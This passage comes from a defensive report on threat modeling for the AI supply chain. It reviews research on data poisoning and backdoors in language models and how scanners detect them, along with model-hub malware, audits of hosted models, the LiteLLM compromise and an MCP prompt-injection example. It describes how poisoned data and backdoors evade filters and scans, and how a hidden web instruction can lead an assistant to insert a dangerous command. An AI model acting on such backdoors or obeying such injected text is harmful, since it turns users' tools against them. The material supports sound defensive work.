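Several later experiments found that clean training helps against backdoors. Souly and colleagues saw the German-switching backdoor fade slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean training, though they did not test realistic safety training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor planted by poisoning 90 of 4,500 examples of refusals (2%), which worked on over 90% of triggered prompts. After clean preference training, which shows a model pairs of better and worse answers, the model behaved the same with and without the trigger.

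*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports on poisoning without a trigger. The researchers added text to public discussions in the training data so that models would favour one named entity over another. After instruction training on clean data, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the shift, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

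Hu and colleagues found nearly the opposite in October 2026. They poisoned only the original training data, then put each model through three clean stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. Their more effective trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which could appear in a user's own request without further action by the attacker. For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the attack worked on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. The final figures for the smaller models were 51.9% and 13.1%. A rare trigger phrase worked on 10.5% of prompts for the largest model.

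These percentages count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts works, which favors the attacker. Hu and colleagues justify this by noting that a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the malicious command, and they did as well as clean models on tests of general ability.

The difference may come from what the later training covered. In the experiment where preference training worked, the backdoor and the training both concerned harmful requests, so the training directly countered the unwanted behaviour. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the clean data taught the agent to use tools but did not contradict the planted link between a file path and a command. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model kept this link as a kind of belief. That explanation is a hypothesis, but it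 fits both results.

If this is right, later training is a reason to trust only the model behaviour it addresses. Training on the retailer's support tickets would probably do little to remove a refund backdoor whose trigger no honest customer types.

### Filtered datasets

A producer can also try to filter out poisoned documents before training, but the filter has to catch nearly all of them because so few can be enough. If an attacker planted 2,500 documents like those of Souly and colleagues and a filter removed 90%, the remaining 250 would be enough for a gibberish backdoor.

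Some poisoned data is also hard for a filter to detect. Hu and colleagues compared documents that imitated chat transcripts with ordinary-looking technical text. A filter could search for the transcripts, but they were much less effective. With the file-path trigger, they worked on 3.2% of prompts at the largest size, compared with 92.7% for the technical text. Souly and colleagues cite a study by Bouaziz and colleagues in which the trigger never appeared in the training text, so a search for it would have found nothing.

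In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues passed a trait from one model to another through training data that showed no visible sign of it. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes the experiment, the researchers instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers. The student sometimes became obsessed with cats too, which showed in its general style as well as in its answer about its favourite animal.

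Someone reading the number sequences would have had no reason to reject them. But Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models, so an analyst can check which base model generated the data. Suppose the retailer buys artificial customer conversations to supplement its tickets. If the vendor generated them with an altered version of the retailer's own base model, the retailer cannot rule out an inherited trait by reading them. If the vendor used an unrelated model, this worry mostly goes away.

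The retailer would have to find out which model the vendor used, but the records may not exist because most developers do not trace a model's ancestry very far.

How widely the effect occurs is also uncertain. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's service, and also found it in an open Qwen model. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power because it trains a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model. Its researchers concentrated on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes models. If they are right, a team could also ask a producer which fine-tuning method it used.

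The trait in this experiment, a fondness for cats, is harmless, and no attacker was trying to plant a working backdoor. The result matters for a threat model because a dataset can pass every check on its content and still carry over a trait from the model that generated it.

### Weaknesses that remain after fine-tuning

The retailer built its assistant by training the public model on support tickets, which changed the model's parameters, and it keeps the new version private. Even so, an attacker who has studied the public model may not have to start again.

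*One Leak Away* (2025) tested whether fine-tuned models inherit their base model's weakness to jailbreak prompts, which are texts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The researchers generated prompts on several pretrained models, using a method that needs access to a model's parameters, and then tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each model. Prompts generated on a version's own base model worked significantly better than prompts generated on an unrelated one. This comparison is useful because some jailbreaks work on almost any model, so their success on a fine-tuned version would not show that it inherited the weakness.

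The researchers suspect that the cause lies in the models' internal representations, the patterns of numbers a model computes while processing text. Earlier work found that these representations stay very similar after fine-tuning.

The retailer's footprint already records that outsiders can read the base model's parameters. This experiment shows that the entry matters more than it seemed to for a file anyone may download, because someone who can read the base model can "indirectly inspect" the retailer's private version. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe such links between assets as dependencies. A capability over one asset also gives the attacker some capability, usually a weaker one, over whatever depends on it.

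Keeping the base model's name secret might slow an attacker down, but there are few popular models to try. Testing is more useful because the retailer can look for this weakness, unlike a backdoor with an unknown trigger, by generating jailbreak prompts on the public model and running them against its own assistant.

### Scanning a model for a backdoor

A team that cannot rule out poisoned data can scan the finished model for backdoors. Some backdoors are provably undetectable, but those proofs do not cover ordinary language models, so experiments are needed to test whether scans work on them.

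IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran TrojAI, a multi-year programme on backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to detecting them. *Weight analysis*, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, is fast but became much less effective on large models. *Trigger inversion*, which works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor, was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, but it takes a lot of computing. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods infeasible for today's large language models.

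Reese and colleagues also found that models develop backdoor-like weaknesses without any attacker. For example, a model trained on images that mostly show cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognize cows. An attacker could exploit this shortcut, so a scanner that flags it has found a real problem, but the flag does not prove that someone tampered with the model. Removing a backdoor without damaging the model also remained unsolved.

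Microsoft released a scanner for language models the following month. As Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, explain, it exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the examples that created the backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and records what the model writes under 510 different settings.
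2. It searches this text for strings that keep recurring.
3. It tests pieces of those strings as possible triggers, looking for signs such as unusually predictable output and attention that stays on the trigger instead of the rest of the prompt.
4. It checks whether any of the ten best candidates really changes the model's behaviour.

The researchers tested the detection method on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and five of six that made the model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

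These are good results from a method that does not need to know the trigger or the bad behaviour in advance. But the 41 models all had essentially the same backdoor, with the same trigger and sentence, so the test covered very few kinds of attack. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

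Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner needs the model file, so it cannot check a hosted model. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and it may miss other types of backdoor. Microsoft recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

A trigger that consists of a subject or tone instead of a fixed phrase may be especially hard to find this way. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers used a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. They sampled 512 texts from the model to see whether the trigger appeared in them. Only one was about Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor. They tested only the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, with one sampling setting and short outputs, so the full scanner might have done somewhat better.

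Two papers from November 2026 examine the change that fine-tuning made to a model instead of the whole model. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read a one-page summary of the change and judged whether it looked suspicious. The backdoors made the fine-tuned model replace one web address with another. The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones, and it described the replacement correctly in all 40 cases. When the researchers removed the lines of the summary that showed the replacement, it flagged none, so it had evidently relied on those lines.

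However, the reviewer's judgement depended heavily on its instructions. When they described the replacement as intended, it flagged only one of the 47. A customer would probably use the producer's description of an update, so a dishonest producer might get a backdoor past the reviewer by describing it as a feature.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that a statistical test on the change in weights caught every backdoor the researchers tried. They then found that the test also flagged two of six clean models, because those two had been trained with a lower learning rate, a setting that controls how much each training step changes the model. Adjusting for the overall size of the change removed both false alarms, and the test still caught all 50 backdoored models in that run. The false-alarm rate can therefore depend on how a model was trained, which the buyer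 often doesn't know.

Both methods need the earlier version of the model for comparison, so they would suit a team that downloads someone's altered copy of a well-known model. They would not help the retailer if the poison entered the original training data, because there would be no clean version to compare with.

A customer of a hosted model can examine only its answers. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a method that repeatedly feeds a model's output back to it as input and watches for bad behaviour. Across six models, this method found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% when the same prompt was repeated. On one model, neither method found anything. Clean models produced a false alarm in 0.17% of rounds. If the rounds were independent, 200 rounds on a clean model would have a 29% chance of at least one false alarm.

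Detection rates also tend to fall when people other than a detector's designers test it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two other recent detectors on their own backdoored models and got lower rates than the designers had published. Yan, Mo and colleagues similarly caution in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that detectors score well on standard benchmarks, but it is unclear whether they would recognize backdoors planted in a different way.

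### How common the attacks are

In all of these experiments, the researchers themselves poisoned the data or the model. The results show what an attacker with that access could achieve, but not how often anyone tries or how many of the models on a public site have a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* makes this point about *Sleeper Agents*, which gives no estimate of how common malicious models are.

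The missing number affects how a team should interpret a scan. Suppose the reviewer that read weight summaries examined 10,000 updates with the same error rates as in its experiment. If ten of the updates had backdoors, it would flag eight or nine of them along with about 220 clean ones, so roughly 96% of its alarms would be false. If 1,000 had backdoors, about four-fifths of its alarms would be real, but an update that passed would still have a 1.7% chance of containing a backdoor. That last estimate holds only if attackers used the kind of backdoor that the researchers tested.

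### Capabilities to assume

The adversary footprint records what an attacker could do, so a team can revise it without knowing how often attacks happen. The table also uses the capability "influence" from Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, which means affecting an asset indirectly, usually by changing something it depends on.

| Ground for trust | Experimental result | Capability to assume |
|---|---|---|
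| The dataset is too large for bad data to matter | 250 documents planted a simple backdoor in models of every size tested, up to 13 billion parameters | Anyone who can contribute a few hundred documents can influence the model |
| Later training cleans the model | Preference training deactivated one backdoor, while another still worked on 92.7% of prompts after three clean stages | The influence lasts into the product, unless later training directly addressed the behaviour |
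| The producer filtered the data | A student model picked up a trait from number sequences that never mentioned it | Whoever controlled the model that generated a dataset can influence a student with the same base model |
| Fine-tuning separates the product from its base model | Jailbreak prompts worked best on versions of the model that produced them | Anyone who can read the base model can indirectly inspect the product's model |
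| A scan found nothing | Scanners caught most backdoors of the kinds tested, with few clean models in some tests | The influence remains possible, except for kinds of backdoor that the scan reliably finds |

The most important change to the retailer's footprint is in the entry for the base model's parameters. The retailer had recorded that outsiders could read the parameters but not write to them, because the fingerprint matched. But someone who contributed to the training data could have influenced the parameters before the producer computed that fingerprint, so the entry should now be "read and influence, but not write".

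## Measurements and incidents in model hubs and hosted services

Researchers have also studied how much access outsiders can get to the datasets, models and services that companies use. They have bought expired web domains, scanned newly uploaded models and sent the same prompts to competing services.

### Datasets that change after someone has checked them

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, has about 400 million, each with a caption. Maintainers of such lists don't distribute the images themselves because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so anyone who wants to train on the images has to download each one from its original website.

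Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker can poison a dataset that is distributed as a list of image addresses. If a website's owner lets its domain name expire after the maintainer compiles the list, the attacker can buy the name and put different images at the old addresses. Anyone who later uses the unchanged list downloads the attacker's images. Carlini and colleagues call this *split-view poisoning*.

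"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" calculated how much of ten datasets an attacker could control by buying expired domains. For $1,000, an attacker could buy between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. For LAION-400M, $60 was enough for 0.01%, or about 40,000 images. Older datasets were easier targets because more of their domains had expired, but new ones were vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released in August 2022, $1,000 would have bought 0.1% of it, because some domains had lapsed during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting it.

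The attack works only if people still download the images. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Their server returned only an error message, so they poisoned nothing. To test the effect of poisoning, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of it, and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model give a chosen image the wrong label 60% of the time.

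Text datasets built from Wikipedia have a similar weakness. Editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but AI developers train on twice-monthly snapshots of the site. The snapshot program goes through the articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. A malicious edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if an editor soon reverts it.

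They estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of English articles this way. They made no edits, and the real figure would be much lower because the estimate ignores Wikipedia's limits on editing speed and its bans on abusive users. But Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to create a simple backdoor, which is a tiny fraction of English Wikipedia. A team whose model was trained on Wikipedia therefore has little reason to rule out "contribute".

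The main remedy for split-view poisoning is a cryptographic fingerprint of each image, which lets a downloader discard any image that has changed. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets began to include fingerprints, and the researchers gave the most popular download tool an option to check them. But three large datasets published in 2023, after the warning, did not include fingerprints.

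Checking fingerprints can also rule out a lot of usable data. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 dataset CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. Most of the others had probably just been resized or saved in another format, and a fingerprint check can't distinguish those changes from an attack. A team that required a match would lose about 60% of the images it could still download.

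If a producer reports that it trained on LAION-400M, a customer still needs to ask when the producer downloaded the images and whether it checked their fingerprints. If the producer checked them, the customer can rule out changes made after the maintainers collected the list, but not bad images that were already online by then.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used the attack. In CC3M, the only domain they found that had changed both its owner and its images belonged to a reseller showing advertisements. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M, but they examined only a few thousand of the roughly four million domains with changed images. The search is some evidence against a large attack, but it could easily have missed a small one.

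### Malicious files on model hubs

*Pickle*, which comes with Python, is the best-known model format that can carry program code. *PickleBall* (2025) studied Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in about 45% of them. For 21% of models, pickle was the only format available. Although safer formats that hold only numbers have existed for years, a team may still have to choose between a model it wants and a format it can load safely.

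In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) measured how often such files contain harmful code. Their tool runs each model in a monitored process and records its system calls, such as those that open a password file or connect to an outside server. They scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs during six weeks in spring 2026. The tool found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of those scanned there.

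Ali and Case describe two of the 41 as real-world malware. One was presented as a version of the language model Qwen2, which would need about 300 megabytes, but its model file was 10 kilobytes. Loading it gave an attacker a command line on the victim's computer. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the platform's scanners flagged it. The other collected information about the computer it ran on and sent it to outside servers. Some of the remaining 39 may have been tests by security researchers, who also upload hostile files to Hugging Face.

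The true number of malicious files was probably higher than 41. Ali and Case ran four older scanners on 10,000 of the models and checked every flagged file. Eight were malicious, and their own tool had found five of those. If it missed the same proportion overall, the total would be about 66, but eight files are too few for a reliable estimate, and there may be malicious files that no scanner flagged.

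The older scanners also raised 557 false alarms on those 10,000 models. They look for functions that an attacker could misuse, and harmless models often contain the same functions. For the furniture retailer, a warning from such a scanner would justify a closer look at the model but would be weak evidence of tampering.

Which scanner is best depends partly on what counts as malicious. The older tools found between 29% and 93% of the 41 models, but this comparison favours Ali and Case's tool, because the 41 are the models it detected. On another group's collection of 84 files labelled malicious, their tool found only 47, fewer than most of its rivals. Many of the files it missed ran hidden code that did no harm, such as printing a message. Someone counting attacks could reasonably leave those out, but a team testing its own loader should include them, because a file that can print a message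 could have run harmful code instead.

None of these tools checks a model's parameters for a backdoor. The scan therefore covers attacks on the computer that loads the model, but not hidden behaviour that any of the 145,000 models may have learned.

Developers often use models even after a scanner has flagged them. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examined 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database listed as unsafe, and found 3,757 of them mentioned in code on GitHub, across 5,040 projects. Apart from models meant for testing, the most widely used was a sentiment classifier, which appeared in 449 projects. Others had fine-tuned it into 24 new models, only four of which had moved to a safer format.

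Nguyen and colleagues then analysed how code in 817 projects used the flagged models. None of the common patterns included a check of where the model came from, and some developers had switched on a setting that lets a model's repository run its own code. The method looks for recurring patterns, so it could have missed a few careful projects. Many of the 16,977 flags may be false alarms, and some developers may have chosen their model before the database listed it. Even so, a team that relies on a model's popularity should not assume that other users have checked it.

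### Signatures and records

Evidence about a model's origin is also scarce. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that Hugging Face let people sign their changes to a model but had no stated policy on signing.

Some producers have since begun to sign their models. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue, but customers still have to set up signature verification for their downloads themselves. Until they do, they cannot base a security assumption on the signature.

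Documentation is more common but usually incomplete. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the labels on 1.92 million Hugging Face models. About 30% named the model they were based on, and only 7.1% named a training dataset. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generated inventories automatically from the site's records, focusing on models that people had visibly reused. On average, less than 20% of the model-card documentation was present. These counts cover what automated tools can read, so they may miss details in a linked paper.

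The records are especially weak for *quantized* models, which are compressed copies that store each number less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer. A third party often does the compression. Any signature by the original producer doesn't cover the compressed copy. The third party can sign the copy, but that wouldn't show that it compressed the original honestly.

Someone else could check a compressed model by repeating the compression and comparing the files. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested whether this was possible for the 200 most-downloaded repositories in August 2026 of models in GGUF, a common format for compressed models. Of these, 198 contained usable files. None of the 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the compression. In every case, the missing item was the software environment, including the compiler settings, which GGUF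 has no field for.

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild files from four of the repositories. They could not reproduce any files of the most common compressed type from the published information alone. After working out two missing details, they exactly reproduced seven of the eight files they tried. So the obstacle is mainly poor record-keeping, which publishers could fix fairly easily.

The retailer ruled out "write" access to its base model's parameters because the file's fingerprint matched the one a well-known producer had published. If its engineers had downloaded a compressed copy from someone else, a matching fingerprint would confirm only that they had the file that person uploaded, and they would need a separate assumption about whoever compressed it.

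### Which model a service runs

A customer of a hosted model has no file to fingerprint. Suppose the retailer rents access to one of Meta's Llama models from a cloud company because outside researchers have studied Llama extensively. That research supports the retailer's assumption only if the cloud company runs the model that Meta published. The cloud company might have compressed the model to save money, added a hidden watermark to the text it generates, or misconfigured it.

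Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check from the answers alone. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a different answer to the same prompt doesn't show that the model is different. The test compares groups of answers instead:

1. Send about 25 prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and collect about ten answers to each prompt from both.
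2. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same character.
3. Calculate the average count for two answers from the trusted copy (a), for two answers from the service (b), and for one answer from each (c).
4. Compute a + b − 2c.

If the service runs the trusted model, all three averages should be about equal and the result should be close to zero. Suppose that a is 12, b is 14 and c is 10 (invented numbers). The result is 6, because answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources. To judge whether a result of 6 could be due to chance, the tester repeats the calculation many times, taking both groups of answers from the trusted copy. If these results almost never reach 6, the tester concludes that the service is running something different.

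In simulations, this test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed or watermarked models. It nearly always detected when one model had replaced another, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where it succeeded about three-quarters of the time.

Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies in summer 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. They compared each service with two trusted copies of its model, one at full precision and one at a commonly accepted lower precision, and flagged the service only if it differed from both. They flagged 11 services: all four from Perplexity, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's four, one of Fireworks AI's four and one of Replicate's two. They flagged none from Azure, Deepinfra, Together AI or Anyscale.

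With the strict threshold, chance alone would be expected to produce less than one false alarm among 31 services. Some differences were also large. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

A flag shows that tests of Meta's model may not apply to the version the customer is renting. It does not show that the company deceived anyone or that its version was worse. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could affect the answers. One of them, Together AI, reported compressing models and still passed every test, so a service can pass after such a change. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

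The audit is also more than two years old, and its 31 services were not a random sample, so 11 in 31 is not an estimate of how often services differ today. The test's ordinary prompts would probably not reveal a backdoor either.

Later researchers have worked on tests that are harder to evade. A dishonest provider could recognise an audit and switch to the genuine model until it ends, or substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduced a method that sends each prompt to the service only once and works with ordinary questions, so an audit looks more like normal use. The paper also reports tests of the method on three large commercial services.

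Customers who buy through an intermediary have more reason to worry. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models. It used the test from Gao and colleagues to compare three of them with the official versions. One sold what it called GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, but its answers to mathematics and science questions differed statistically from those of OpenAI's own service. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) offers a cheaper test for such intermediaries, tried on simulated swaps among 16 models.

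These comparisons use answers from the official service as the reference, so they also work for models whose parameters are secret. But they can't show whether the official service has changed. A customer can check for that by comparing the service's current answers with its earlier ones. The retailer could save a few hundred answers on the day its assistant goes live, then ask the same questions every month. A changed result would not identify the cause, but it would be a good reason to reconsider any assumption that depended on earlier testing.

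An average can also hide rare failures. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures both the average difference from a reference model and the most extreme differences over long sequences of text. The extremes varied across its seven snapshots of hosted services. Such extremes matter most for an agent that performs hundreds of steps, since one badly wrong step can spoil the whole task.

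### The reuse of deleted account names

Most developers fetch a model from Hugging Face by giving the author's and model's names. In *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, showed that this was unsafe because anyone could re-register the name of a deleted author account, upload a different model under the old model's name, and wait for other people's software to download it. This attack is very similar to buying an expired domain that an image dataset links to.

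Requesting a deleted model produces an error, which a developer might notice. The problem is harder to spot if the author transferred the model to another account, for example after an acquisition. Hugging Face then redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so code that uses the old name keeps working. If the original account is later deleted and an attacker registers its name, the redirection stops and the same request fetches the attacker's model.

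Saraf and Balassiano tested whether an attacker could reuse abandoned account names on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both let customers deploy models from Hugging Face. On each platform they found models whose authors had deleted their accounts. They registered an abandoned name, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own computer, and deployed it. This gave them access to the machine running the model, though on Google's platform the access was limited to an isolated environment with few permissions. They removed the code after the demonstration. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim.

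The developers had assumed that a name would always lead to the same producer because the name had worked before and, on Google's platform, had a green tick beside it. The tick meant only that Google had verified that the model could run there. The producer's reputation was real, but it belonged to the people who had left rather than to the name.

Several parties could have prevented the problem. Hugging Face allowed the reuse of names, and the cloud platforms kept listing models whose authors had left. For a team that uses such a model, both of these are outside product scope, but the line of code that fetches the model by name alone is a vulnerability within scope, which the team can fix without waiting for anyone else. Saraf and Balassiano recommend specifying the exact version of the model, which a newly created repository would not contain, or keeping a copy in trusted storage.

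After Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocking those models from deployment. In September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano wrote that anyone who fetched models by name alone was still at risk. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* gives the same account of Google's response.

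### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a free software package that lets a program send requests to many companies' models in the same way. On 24 March 2026, attackers known as TeamPCP published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. The code stole data including passwords and access keys for cloud services. The second version also contained a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so a developer could trigger the theft without using LiteLLM.

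The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's maintainer, Berri AI, ran each time it built the package. According to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), the campaign began with a compromise of Trivy on 19 March. The compromised scanner let the attackers publish to PyPI as LiteLLM's maintainer. VPNCentral's *TeamPCP backdoored LiteLLM on PyPI after the Trivy compromise* reports that Berri AI confirmed this route.

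Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. CipherWatch's *TeamPCP Backdoors LiteLLM on PyPI* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while a report from the security company Snyk, reproduced in Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON*, gives about three hours. The longer figure fits better with a timeline from the security company Integrity360, in which researchers discovered the attack 69 minutes after the first upload.

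The difference between 40 minutes and three hours affects any estimate of the damage. LiteLLM gets about 3.4 million downloads a day. If downloads were spread evenly and all fetched the newest version, there would have been about 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes or 425,000 in three hours. The number of affected organisations must be far smaller, because one company's build system may download the package hundreds of times a day and many projects specify an older version.

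LiteLLM's users had assumed that anything published on PyPI under its name came from its maintainer. This was reasonable because publishing there required the maintainer's credentials and the package was very widely used. However, neither fact ruled out stolen credentials, and the package's popularity gave the attackers more victims.

For a company that used LiteLLM, the theft of the publishing credentials was outside product scope, but its own practice of automatically installing the newest version was in scope. For Berri AI, LiteLLM's developer, the Trivy scanner was the consumed asset, but Berri AI itself decided to let the scanner run where it could reach those credentials. A threat model for LiteLLM would therefore have needed both a security assumption about the scanner and an in-scope vulnerability in the build process. Teams can easily leave a scanner out of such an analysis because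 they think of it as a defence and it never becomes part of the finished product.

PyPI removed the two versions, and users had to go back to an earlier one. Anyone who had run the malicious code was still at risk, because the attackers might already have had their keys. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* reports that the security company Sonatype advised replacing every exposed credential and, in many cases, rebuilding the affected machines from a clean state. An affected AI team would also have had to reconsider its assumptions about its datasets and models, because stolen cloud keys might have let the attackers read or change them.

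The attack was discovered quickly because the malware had a bug. Integrity360 reports that the malware repeatedly started copies of itself until it crashed a researcher's machine. Without the bug, it might have run undetected for days.

The incidents that people discover are not a random sample, which is a problem for learning from incidents in general. Stolen credentials and crashed computers leave evidence, and security companies have a commercial reason to find and publish it. A backdoored model may leave no evidence until someone uses the trigger, and even then the result may look like an ordinary mistake. OECD's *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026), an entry in a public list of AI incidents, is an example of a software compromise that was discovered and counted. If such a list contains many software compromises and few poisoned models, poisoning may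 be rare, or people may not be noticing it.

### The dispute over Model Context Protocol

LiteLLM's maintainer accepted that its package had been compromised, but another case, made public in April 2026, involved a dispute over whether a flaw existed.

The dispute concerned Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools. In one common arrangement, called STDIO, the AI application starts each tool as a program on the same computer, using a command from a settings file. The company OX Security found that the official MCP software ran any command it received, and that in several products an outsider could influence that command.

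TechTalks' *Anthropic's MCP vulnerability* (2026) describes an example involving Windsurf, a programming tool with an AI assistant. A developer visits a website containing a hidden instruction for the assistant. The assistant adds a dangerous command to the MCP settings file, and Windsurf runs it without asking the developer.

In OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, the company blames the design of the protocol. It reports that it repeatedly asked Anthropic for a fix at the source, which it believes would have protected millions of users at once, and that Anthropic declined because the behaviour was "expected". OX had four suggestions, listed in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post very critical of Anthropic:

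- replace free-form commands with a declared list of what a tool may run
- block high-risk programs by default
- require developers to switch on a clearly labelled dangerous mode before a command can include changing text
- have marketplaces accept only tools with a security description signed by a verified developer.

Anthropic, LangChain and Microsoft all replied that the software works as designed. According to TechTalks, they argue that a universal standard should be flexible and not restrict which programs developers can run. On this view, the STDIO arrangement is meant to start programs, and the flaw lies in any product that lets a stranger's text reach the command. Tom's Hardware adds that Anthropic had donated MCP to a Linux Foundation body the previous December. That body might also be responsible for making a change.

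The two sides mostly agree about what the software does but disagree about who should prevent the harm. The flexibility argument is strong against blocking particular programs, because developers have legitimate uses for powerful ones and an attacker may be able to misuse a program that seems harmless. It is weaker against the dangerous-mode setting, because developers who need free-form commands could still switch it on. Nguyen and colleagues' finding that developers often leave permissive settings in place also supports OX, since many integrators probably won't add a check that the official software leaves out.

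OX's figures of more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers are harder to interpret because they measure how widely people use the software, not how many installations let an outsider reach the command. Counting those installations would require examining each product.

This risk is easy to miss because each party can record an assumption that the other handles it. The protocol's makers can leave it out of their threat model because they consider checking the commands to be the integrator's job. An integrator can leave it out because the official software comes from a reputable company and so presumably checks the commands, but it does not.

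A company that builds on MCP can correct its own analysis without settling who should have designed the protocol differently. If untrusted text can reach the command in its product, the product has an in-scope vulnerability. Anthropic's refusal is useful evidence because producers rarely state so plainly what their software will not prevent. The company should assume that anyone who can change the settings file can run programs on the machine, and restrict which people and AI assistants can change it.

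## Recording, reviewing and withdrawing an assumption

On 23 March 2026, a company could reasonably assume that any new version of LiteLLM on PyPI came from the package's maintainer. A day later this was false, although the company's own product had not changed. Keeping such an assumption current therefore takes different work from keeping a flaw fixed.

### Closing a vulnerability

Shostack, in *The output of a threat modeling session*, recommends filing threats as bugs and, ideally, closing each one when a test confirms the problem no longer happens. For the retailer's order look-up, a test could log in as one customer, request another's order, and pass only if the server refuses. Engineers who run it after every code change will also notice if the flaw comes back.

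Shostack's 2014 book *Threat Modeling* advises teams to check these bugs again shortly before release, and to re-examine their diagram of the system in case a decision during development has "accidentally altered the reality underlying the model". A team can review the decisions it made within product scope, but a producer can change how it trains or stores an AI model without telling its customers.

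No test can confirm the assumption that nobody outside the producer could write to the model file, so the team can only check from time to time whether its reasons for the assumption still hold. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement of principles by practitioners, lists "continuous refinement over a single delivery" as a value.

### What to record

Shostack's book has a template for assumptions, with fields for the impact if the assumption is wrong, whom to ask about it, and who will follow up. This works well when a colleague knows the answer. If the assumption is "passwords are encrypted", whoever runs the database can either confirm the control or reveal a vulnerability.

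For a downloaded model, the team has to ask someone at the producer, who may not reply or may not know that anyone broke in. The entry could stay open for years, so the team also needs to record why it believes the assumption and what would change its mind. The retailer's entry for its base model might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Asset and version | Base model, version 2.1, downloaded on 10 March, with the file's fingerprint |
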